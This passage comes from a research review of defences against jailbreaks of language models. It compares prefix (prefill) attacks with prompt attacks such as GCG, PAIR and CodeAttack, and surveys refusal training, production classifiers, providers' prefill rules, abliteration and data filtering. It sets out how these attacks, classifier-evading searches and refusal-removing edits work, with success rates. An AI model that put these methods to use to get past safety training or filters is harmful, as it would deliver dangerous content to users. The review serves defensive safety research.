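|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefix | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |

R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack it was trained against, but PAIR still succeeded 59.9% of the time. Training against one prompt attack can therefore fail to protect even against another prompt attack. The prefix attack succeeded much less often on R2D2 than on the ordinary chat model, which fits the idea that GCG and prefix attacks both depend on the opening of the response. But the comparison is loose, because R2D2 had only supervised training and the chat model isn't exactly R2D2 before its adversarial training.

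Circuit breakers worked against both kinds of attack. Refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3, and scores for conversation quality hardly changed. Xie and colleagues report much greater harm to Llama-3, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 42.8%. The lower score is probably a copying error, because their table gives the same GSM8K and general-knowledge scores, to two decimal places, for the circuit-breaker versions of Llama-3 and Mistral. Zou, Phan and colleagues found that Llama-3's average over six benchmarks, including GSM8K, fell by only half a point.

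CodeAttack was again harder to stop than the prefix attack. In Xie and colleagues' tests on the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3, CodeAttack succeeded 45.7% of the time and the prefix attack 0.6%.

Later attacks designed around the defence succeeded far more often. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning search for prompts succeeded every time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) also reports 100% success, using an attack that alters the numbers representing the input tokens instead of the text. That attack requires a local copy of the model, and it succeeded just as often on ordinary models such as Llama-2, so this result is weak evidence about circuit breakers in particular. Both attacks change the input. A fixed output prefix, which circuit breakers usually stop, is a much weaker test than a prefix written specifically to defeat them.

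### Latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), each training step searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model likely to give a chosen harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The aim is to imitate the internal effect of a jailbreak without having to find the prompt that would cause it.

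On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues found that this training cut the success rate of the prefix attack from 86.8% to 0% and of GCG from 24% to 2%, but of CodeAttack only from 87.1% to 49.2%. The GSM8K score fell from 75.4% to 60.4%. In Coalson and Hong's tests, prompt attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on average over five models, although the Llama-2 version answered only 10% of the XSTest requests. Each training update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning.

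A related method from 2024, continuous adversarial training, changes the numerical form of the input tokens. Xie and colleagues found that the success rate of prefix attacks on Llama-2 fell from 30.1% to 0.2% with this training. However, Coalson and Hong found that a Llama-2 model trained this way answered only 20% of the XSTest requests, so much of the drop could come from general over-refusal rather than from protection against prompt attacks carrying over to prefix attacks.

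*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that latent adversarial training covers too narrow a range of harmful behaviour to match real jailbreaks. It proposes drawing varied harmful responses from the model without choosing a target answer in advance, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

### Training several refusal directions

Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training tries to give the model several independent refusal directions, so that losing one doesn't disable refusal. It repeats three steps, ten times in all:

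1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from the activations at all layers and tokens.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests without them, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The second step replaces each activation $\mathbf{u}$ with $\mathbf{u} - QQ^{\top}\mathbf{u}$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. The training seems to achieve its internal aim, since removing all ten directions from the finished Llama-3-8B model raised harmful answers to plain requests from 0% to only 1%.

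Fail-closed training reduced the average success rate of the six prompt attacks from 28.4% to 1.6% across five models. On the same tests, recovery training averaged 11.1% and latent adversarial training averaged 2.1%. The difference between 2.1% and 1.6% isn't statistically significant. Fail-closed training had a clearer advantage in avoiding over-refusal. Its models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other methods.

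The average success rate of prefix attacks fell only from 49.6% to 21.7%. In these attacks, Coalson and Hong planted the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative response. The success rate varied widely by model, from at most 5.5% on both Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B to between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points, and the other four models average about 6%.

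Llama-3-8B was also the model that fail-closed training protected best against prompt attacks, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. Its several independent ways to refuse at the start of a response evidently didn't help once an attacker had written the start. The training never shows the model a harmful opening, so Llama-3 may never have learned to use those ways to refuse later in a response. That doesn't explain why Gemma and Qwen did so well after the same training. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need training on prefixes as well.

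### Adding prefixes to the training

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, combines the two approaches. It trains the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is removed at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which the model must learn to follow with a refusal. Xie and colleagues tested each part separately on Llama-3-8B.

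| Training | Prefix | CodeAttack | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 62% |
| With harmful openings | 3.0% | 46.7% | 50% |
| With refusal direction removed | 83.7% | 5.2% | 50% |
| With both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% |

Adding harmful openings to training stopped the prefix attack but left CodeAttack mostly working, while removing the refusal direction during training did the reverse. This suggests that the three attacks don't all rely on one weakness, since either change should then have reduced all of them. GCG's success rate fell sharply only when training included both changes. GCG's suffix search may exploit whichever weakness is left, either by making a compliant opening likely or by suppressing refusal more generally.

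This is the best evidence so far that the two kinds of attack rely on partly different weaknesses, but it comes from one model and a GCG test of only 100 requests. The separation between the attacks also doesn't always hold. On Mistral-7B, full DeepRefusal training cut the prefix attack to 0.2% but left CodeAttack at 73.5%, so removing the refusal direction during training doesn't always stop disguised requests.

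DeepRefusal makes a model refuse more harmless requests when it removes the refusal direction more often during training. At the chosen setting, the Llama-3 model refused 28.5% of borderline harmless requests, and this rose to 49.5% when the direction was always removed. GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.4% to 72.4%. Coalson and Hong found more over-refusal on a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, where DeepRefusal answered 38% of the harmless XSTest requests and fail-closed training answered all of them. DeepRefusal had the lower prompt-attack success rate on that model, at 0.7% against 1.9%.

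### Matching the response to the plain request

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an attacked request as it would to the same request without the attack. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared four versions, one that matches the model's outputs and three that match its internal states.

To train outputs against a prefix attack, they record the original model's probabilities for the first word of its reply to the plain request. They then train the model to give similar probabilities at each position in the planted text. If $P_0$ is the original model, the main part of the loss is

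$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big).$$

A model that would normally begin with "I can't" learns to favour those words after "Sure", "Sure, here", and so on. The effect is much like that of recovery training, but the target comes from the model's own probabilities instead of a written refusal.

Gautam and colleagues measured how much a planted opening raised the compliance rate compared with the plain request. On 50 new requests, this increase fell from 52 percentage points to 0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 to 0 on Gemma-3-27B. The models may still have complied with some requests, but the opening no longer raised the rate. Llama's score on a general-knowledge test fell by less than one point.

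Matching internal states can't work in the same way. These methods compare activations or attention on the tokens that the plain and attacked inputs share. In a prefix attack, those tokens all come before the planted text, so it can't affect their activations or attention. These already match exactly, and training has nothing to correct. The inputs differ only in the planted tokens, which have no counterparts in the plain request. Two of these methods left the prefix scores roughly unchanged, except that one raised Gemma's from 36% to 80%. The lack of a training signal doesn't explain that increase.

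The ranking was different for prompt attacks. On the ClearHarm part of the jailbreak test, matching attention reduced the average success rate across five models from 35% to 27%, while matching outputs left it at 36%. However, matching attention raised the rate on Qwen3-4B from 6% to 27%.

Gautam and colleagues also tested directly for transfer, using Gemma-3-27B. After output matching on prompt jailbreaks, the prefix measure fell from 0.52 to 0.34, while the jailbreak success rate went from 0.49 to 0.51. Training on prompt jailbreaks therefore appears to have protected the model against prefix attacks but not against the jailbreaks themselves.

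This result is hard to rely on. The same paper elsewhere gives the untrained Gemma model a prefix score of 0.36, which would make the improvement negligible. The table also lists 0.87 as the jailbreak success rate of a model trained to stay calm under repeated rejection, but the appendix reports 0.87 as that model's refusal rate. Even if the numbers were correct, a single model could show only that protection sometimes transfers, not how often.

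### Training on long conversations

Ma and colleagues trained their SHALLOWDEFEND models only on prompt attacks, using Crescendo and four other multi-turn methods. In the simpler version, the model writes down whether it will refuse or comply before giving its final reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it for deciding to refuse in harmful conversations and comply in harmless ones.

Across five sets of multi-turn attacks, the share of unsafe replies fell from 40.1% to 9.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.9% to 6.6% on Qwen3-8B. On Llama, however, 41.5% of conversations written by human attackers still succeeded. General ability barely changed, but the refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen.

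Ma and colleagues then tried two kinds of planted text. When they wrote in a decision to comply, the trained models still gave safe replies far more often than the untrained ones. In the second test, they wrote in a decision to refuse, followed by the first tokens of a real harmful reply. A handful of these tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model held up well against short prefixes but weakened gradually as they grew longer. The trained Qwen model gained little, and with longer prefixes it did about as badly as the untrained one.

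The protection against prompt attacks therefore extended partly to prefix attacks, but less so on the model that had improved more against prompt attacks. Ma and colleagues designed the method for attackers who control only the user's messages, and they don't claim that it stops prefix attacks.

### How far protection carries over

The table gives success rates before and after training unless noted. The tests used different requests and judges, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

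| Method and model | Trained on | Prompt attacks | Prefix attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, Llama-2-7B | Harmful openings | GCG: 65.6% → 19.0% | 57.0% → 4.5% |
| R2D2, Mistral-7B (compared with the chat model) | GCG suffixes | GCG: 88.7% → 7.8%; PAIR: 69.5% → 59.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | Activations on harmful answers | GCG: 44.5% → 2.5%; PAIR: 18.7% → 7.5% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
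| Latent adversarial training, Llama-3-8B | Altered activations | GCG: 24% → 2%; CodeAttack: 87.1% → 49.2% | 86.8% → 0% |
| Fail-closed training, five models | Removal of refusal directions | Six attacks: 28.4% → 1.6% | 49.6% → 21.7% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B | Removal of refusal direction, harmful openings | GCG: 24% → 2%; CodeAttack: 87.1% → 0.2% | 86.8% → 0.4% |
| Output consistency, Gemma-3-27B | Planted openings | Not reported | Added compliance: 36% → 0% |
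| Output consistency, Gemma-3-27B | Prompt jailbreaks | 49% → 51% | Added compliance: 52% (or 36%) → 34% |
| SHALLOWDEFEND, Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-turn prompts | 40.1% → 9.6% | Safer, but less so as prefixes lengthen |

A training method that stops both attacks is weak evidence that they exploit the same weakness, because broad training could fix two weaknesses at once. Cases where training helped against only one attack are more informative, and they suggest that Qi and colleagues' claim is partly right. Prefix attacks and suffix searches both depend on the model continuing from a compliant opening, and training on examples where the model begins to comply and then refuses makes both attacks less effective. Those examples did little to stop disguised requests such as CodeAttack, which exploit a different weakness, at least on some models.

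The results also show that testing a model against one attack can't replace testing it against the other. After fail-closed training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of prompt attacks but more than 83% of prefix attacks.

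## Filters and access rules in deployed systems

Training changes how a model responds once an attack reaches it. A company that hosts a model can also place filters around it and restrict what callers may send. Prompt attacks and prefix attacks take different forms, so a filter that catches one can miss the other.

### What each filter has to work with

In a prefix attack, the user's message can be a plainly worded harmful request. Such a request is the easiest case for an input filter that looks for dangerous topics, but a filter that looks for odd text has nothing unusual to detect. For example, Jain and colleagues' basic perplexity filter lets every plain AdvBench request through by design, so it would pass the user's message in every ordinary prefix attack on that benchmark.

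A GCG suffix is odd text and leaves the request readable, so either filter may catch the prompt. A fluent disguise gets past the perplexity filter and may also hide the topic. The results in the table are as expected from how each filter works.

| Check | Plain request, planted opening | Gibberish suffix | Fluent disguise | Encoded request and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-text filter on the user's message | Misses | Catches | Misses | Probably catches |
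| Topic filter on the user's message | Probably catches | Probably catches | May miss | Misses unless it can decode |
| Output filter | Probably catches | Probably catches | Depends on how plain the answer is | Misses unless it can decode |
| Ban on prefill | Stops the attack | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Filters can reverse the ranking of the two attacks. The earlier toy calculation had a single chance $c$ of getting past the filters, which splits into one for the input and one for the output:

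$$P(\text{harm}) = c_{\text{in}} \times a \times h \times c_{\text{out}}.$$

In an invented example, $h$ is 0.8 for both attacks. Without filters, a prefix attack succeeds 80% of the time and a disguised prompt with $a = 0.6$ succeeds 48% of the time. Filters are then added that pass 5% of plain requests and 10% of plain harmful answers, but 60% of disguised requests and 30% of the answers they produce. With these filters, the prefix attack succeeds 0.4% of the time and the disguised prompt 8.6%, so the disguised prompt is now the more successful attack. Li and colleagues saw the same reversal on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where filters were one possible cause.

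A filter's effectiveness also depends on how much of the exchange it checks. An attacker could write most of a harmful answer as a long prefix and leave the model to fill in a few details. Those details might look like a harmless list to an output filter that checks only the new text. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* found that conventional content filters gave limited protection against prefix attacks, and that a detector did better when it examined how the request and the planted opening worked together. Brůna and colleagues also favour screening planted text, but warn that it adds overhead and that attackers can target the screening model too.

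### Anthropic's production classifiers

The best-documented filters on a hosted model are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model used the list to generate many example requests and answers, including versions rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers used these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier updates its score at every token, so it can stop a response partway through.

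The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a demonstration version of the system by getting answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them by using a single jailbreak for every question. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing incriminating words with innocent ones. These are all prompt attacks, and most of them also disguise the answer. A prefix attack on a plain request tends to produce a plain answer, which should be easier for the output classifier to recognise, although the published results don't test this directly.

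Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed some of the known failures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first output classifier read the response without the conversation that led to it, so attackers could evade it by having the model refer to dangerous materials by agreed code words, or by scattering a harmful request through harmless text for the model to reassemble. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the response together with the conversation. This should also help with long prefixes, provided the operator includes the planted text in what the classifier reads.

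Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in two stages. A lightweight check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The system includes linear probes on the model's activations. Together, these changes cut compute 40-fold compared with running the exchange classifier on everything, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. Probes are especially promising against prefix attacks because a planted opening can't alter the activations before it, and Kwon found that the model still represented the request as harmful in those earlier activations.

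However, results from human attackers may not predict what automated attacks can do. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) built an automated search that needs no feedback beyond whether the classifier flagged each query. The search found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and also defeated GPT-5's input classifier. Because it triggers a large number of flags, they recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

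A provider can act on patterns in requests only if it knows whose requests they are. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a feature from October 2026 that lets a business identify which of its customers each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict a single customer instead of the whole business.

The same notes show that the classifiers refuse some requests before any output and others mid-response, when an attacker may already have received some text. The refusals carry labels such as "bio", and one label covers attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Classifiers built for a few subjects don't block requests outside them, so refusal training has to stop those requests. Much of AdvBench, which includes requests for phishing emails and counterfeit goods, probably falls outside the subjects that Constitutional Classifiers were first built to cover.

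Not every hosted model has strong filters switched on. Brůna and colleagues note, for example, that Google's adjustable filters for Gemini 3 models are off by default.

### Which providers accept prefill

Access rules are changing quickly, and the trend is to remove prefill. Brůna and colleagues tabulated the rules as of about May 2026. OpenAI's main endpoints ignored an unfinished assistant message. Google's native endpoint for Gemini 3 didn't support prefill, but Google's endpoint for software written for OpenAI's format still did. DeepSeek accepted a planted opening and planted reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a planted opening, while some later Claude models rejected one.

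In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one commenter regrets that the company has no plans to offer prefill because it is so effective that it gets around some of the safety training. According to Do, the commenter is an OpenAI engineer. Users in another thread, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, explain that the API always opens a new assistant message. The model may happen to continue from the supplied text or may start again.

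Anthropic ended support for prefill, in which the last message of a request is an unfinished assistant message, with its Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that these models return an error if they receive a prefill, while earlier models still accept one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*, Haiku 4.5 accepts prefill only when thinking (its reasoning mode) is off, and Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, rejects it whether thinking is on or off. Anthropic is also retiring models that accept prefill. In September, it scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30.

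Google has made a similar change. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, both of its native APIs return an error for any request that ends with a message from the model. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* tells developers to remove prefilled turns when they upgrade. Jacey (2026), in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Migration*, dates the change to 21 July 2026 and reports that Google will apply it to every later model. It is unclear whether these rules apply at the compatibility endpoint, which Brůna and colleagues tested only with Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

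DeepSeek is the clearest exception among the large providers. Its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* explains how to mark the last assistant message as a prefix, and its *Chat Completions API* documents a field for supplying reasoning with that message.

| Service | Unfinished assistant message at the end of a request |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's main endpoints | Ignored (2026 test) |
| Claude 4.6 and later | Rejected |
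| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted with thinking off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Unsupported |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compatibility endpoint | Accepted (2026 test) |
| DeepSeek, beta endpoint | Accepted, with optional reasoning |
| Common software for running models locally | Accepted by default |

Whether prefill is available can depend more on the company that serves a model than on the company that made it. In Do's tests, published in April 2026, Amazon's Bedrock service rejected prefill for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, but anyone running the same models with popular server software such as Ollama or vLLM could use it. Microsoft's Azure accepted requests to GPT-4o that ended with an assistant message, but the attack rarely worked there, perhaps because the service opened a new message after the planted one.

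Anthropic's ban on prefill blocks one way to plant text, but it doesn't affect assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. An attacker can still invent a complete earlier reply from the model and include it in the prompt. Brůna and colleagues name other features that can steer how a response begins, including system text that dictates its form and settings that make chosen tokens more likely. They conclude that fixing one API feature is necessary but not sufficient.

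Planting reasoning is also becoming harder on Claude, though for a different reason. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the caller sends back with the next message. For Anthropic's newest models, the API also checks that nothing before a block has changed. This is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. A caller can still drop the blocks and send an altered history, so the check isn't a general defence against forged conversations.

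### What developers lose without prefill

Prefill's legitimate uses help explain why providers offered it despite the risk. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended it for enforcing data formats, skipping introductions and keeping a role-play character consistent. DeepSeek's example starts the response with the marker for a Python code block so that the model writes only code.

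Anthropic now suggests a replacement for each use of prefilling. Developers who need a strict format can supply a schema that the response must follow. To avoid an introduction, they can use the system prompt to ask for a direct answer. To resume an interrupted response, they can quote its last words in the user's message and ask Claude to continue.

The last replacement moves the opening words from the start of the response, after the assistant header, to the end of the user's message, before the header. An attacker can do this too, but on Llama-3 the same openings worked far less often there than at the start of the response.

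Anthropic says some developers also used prefill to get past unnecessary refusals. This use is hard to distinguish from an attack. According to the company, newer models refuse more appropriately, so developers no longer need prefill for this purpose. Developers whose harmless requests are still refused have lost a reliable workaround.

Some software broke when prefill became unavailable. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports silent failures and malformed requests in its framework for building AI agents, which Agno fixed by automatically adding a user message to the end of the conversation. In *HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, a user of another tool reports that ordinary chat worked but file creation failed, apparently because file creation relied on prefill. These are minor problems for most developers,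 but researchers who want to insert a token in the middle of a response and have the model continue from there have no close substitute.

Blocking output prefixes also limits what outside safety researchers can test. Brůna and colleagues could measure how well Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted prefixes because its API accepted them. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same test on Haiku 5.5 through the ordinary API, so the public knows that the API blocks prefixes but not how the model would behave if they were allowed again.

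### How developers test their own models

System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, partly fill this gap. For its 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested prompt attacks by adding known jailbreaks to requests the model should refuse. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefill as an evaluation criterion, citing the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither practice provides the needed comparison of the same requests under both attacks, with and without the filters.

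Do recommends that developers keep testing prefixes after banning them, because a change of settings or hosting company can bring prefill back. The compatibility endpoint for Gemini 3 shows how this can happen.

Researchers also use planted text to test for things other than jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues, in their study of prefill awareness, describe evaluations that begin with a transcript in which the assistant has already done something seriously wrong, and measure whether the model continues the misbehaviour. If the model can tell that it didn't write the transcript, good behaviour in the test may not show how it would behave after a mistake of its own.

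### Whether models notice planted text

A model that noticed a planted opening might refuse to follow it, and this defence would need no filter or access rule. Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. A model detects the planted text if, when asked, it correctly answers that someone else inserted it. It resists if its continuation moves away from the position expressed in that text.

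The experiment started with 1,527 harmless two-option questions and kept only those on which a model's preference was stable across seven phrasings. The planted text argued for the option the model had not preferred, and it appeared in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in a complete earlier reply.

The headline measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: planted text that the model flags, and its own text that it leaves alone. A model that guesses scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on altered reasoning, because it flagged about 35% of the planted text and none of its own:

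$$\tfrac{1}{2}(35.2\% + 100\%) = 67.6\%.$$

It resisted 48.6% of the time, so it often returned to its own preference without flagging anything. Across models and kinds of planted text, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

That figure compares averages for whole models and conditions, so it can hide a link at the level of individual responses. For altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but followed it in 11% of trials, and resisted it without flagging it in 25%. These rounded figures imply that it both flagged and resisted the text in about 24%. It therefore resisted roughly two-thirds of the insertions it flagged and under two-fifths of those it didn't. The results were much less encouraging for text planted at the start of the answer, which is closest to the standard prefix attack. There, the model flagged the text but still followed it in 28%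 of trials.

The abilities to flag a text and to resist it seem to depend on different cues. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while disagreement with the model's preference mainly affected whether it resisted. In every model tested, the odds of resistance were at least 6.5 times higher when the text argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it.

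These results don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues chose trivial preferences because a model might reject harmful text for its content without detecting that it was planted. In a real prefix attack, refusal training also makes the model more likely to abandon the planted text, while the user's request makes it more likely to continue. The 48.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for real attacks.

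Results from more realistic transcripts are also hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts that showed an assistant misbehaving, but the test did not include the model's own misbehaviour for comparison. On ordinary programming transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. In another test, the evaluation software accidentally inserted formatting tags. Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue, and removing them changed the results substantially. An attacker who matched the model's usual style and formatting might therefore avoid detection.

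### Open-weight models and edited refusals

Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out all these filters and rules and edit the model itself. The usual edit, called abliteration, permanently removes the refusal direction from the model's parameters, so the model rarely refuses anything.

One objection to defending open-weight models against prefix attacks is that an attacker can use an edited copy of the model instead. Struppek and colleagues compared prefix attacks with edited copies on three models, using the ClearHarm requests. They gave each edited model five tries per request, without a planted prefix.

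| Model | Best prefix strategy, 5 tries | All prefixes, 115 tries | Edited model, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty for prefixes | 92.2% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90% | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 75.4% | 78.2% |

Struppek and colleagues say the edited models roughly matched the results with all prefixes. But with five tries each, editing beat the best prefix strategy on gpt-oss-120b and, by a wide margin, on Qwen3-Next Thinking. On Qwen3-Next Instruct, both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. Prefixes written for the Thinking model closed the gap between the two methods on that model when the attacker also ended its reasoning early.

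GPT-5.2 also judged pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefix attack's answer better 86.9% of the time. For the Qwen models, it rated the edited model's answer better 85.8% of the time for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. Prefixes tailored to the Thinking model raised the prefix attack's share of wins to 28.5%.

For each request in this comparison, Struppek and colleagues took the most helpful answer from each method, favouring longer ones, and they usually had many more answers to choose from for the prefix attack. This makes the edited Qwen models' advantage more impressive and the result for gpt-oss less so. The researchers call the comparison preliminary and add that editing may damage a model's general abilities.

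The objection is strong when the attacker is determined and has suitable hardware. Editing a model takes more skill than typing "Sure, here is", but one person can do it and publish the edited model for everyone else. An attacker can also train the model further on harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues showed with Llama-2. Resistance to prefix attacks adds little security against someone who can download an edited copy.

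Prefix resistance matters more when someone else hosts the model. A customer who reaches an open-weight model through a company's API can't change its parameters but may be able to use prefill. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash has public parameters, and DeepSeek's own API also lets customers write the start of the model's response. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people will only use them through a host. Prefix resistance is also useful between a model's release and the appearance of a good version with edited parameters, though that period may be short.

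### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Developers of open-weight models can also keep dangerous information out of the training data, which doesn't rely on refusals or on filters on the deployed system. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological weapons and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to pick out candidate documents and a classifier to examine those more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

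The filtered models did little better than chance on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. More importantly for open-weight models, the filtered models still lacked much of this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers report more than ten times the resistance of earlier defences added after a model's initial training.

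In the toy calculation, data removal lowers $h$ for both attacks. An affirmative opening, a clever disguise or editing out the refusal direction can make the model willing to answer, but none of them supplies facts the model never learned. The defence fails when those facts reach the model another way. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the context, for example from a search tool. A long prefix could also supply it, but an attacker who could write that prefix would already have the information.

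Removing dangerous material from training data suits narrow bodies of specialised knowledge. It would do much less to stop a model from writing a phishing email, which needs only general writing ability. Developers also have to decide before training what to remove, and some dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary medical research.

Attack success rates could easily fail to reflect the benefit of filtering training data. OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of gpt-oss, yet for every ClearHarm request, prefix attacks on gpt-oss-120b obtained at least one answer that both judges rated harmful. The filtering may have left too much behind, or the requests may have needed only general information. Some of the answers may also have been confident but wrong, and Struppek and colleagues didn't check their accuracy. To measure this defence, a tester has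 to check whether the answers are correct as well as whether the model gives them.
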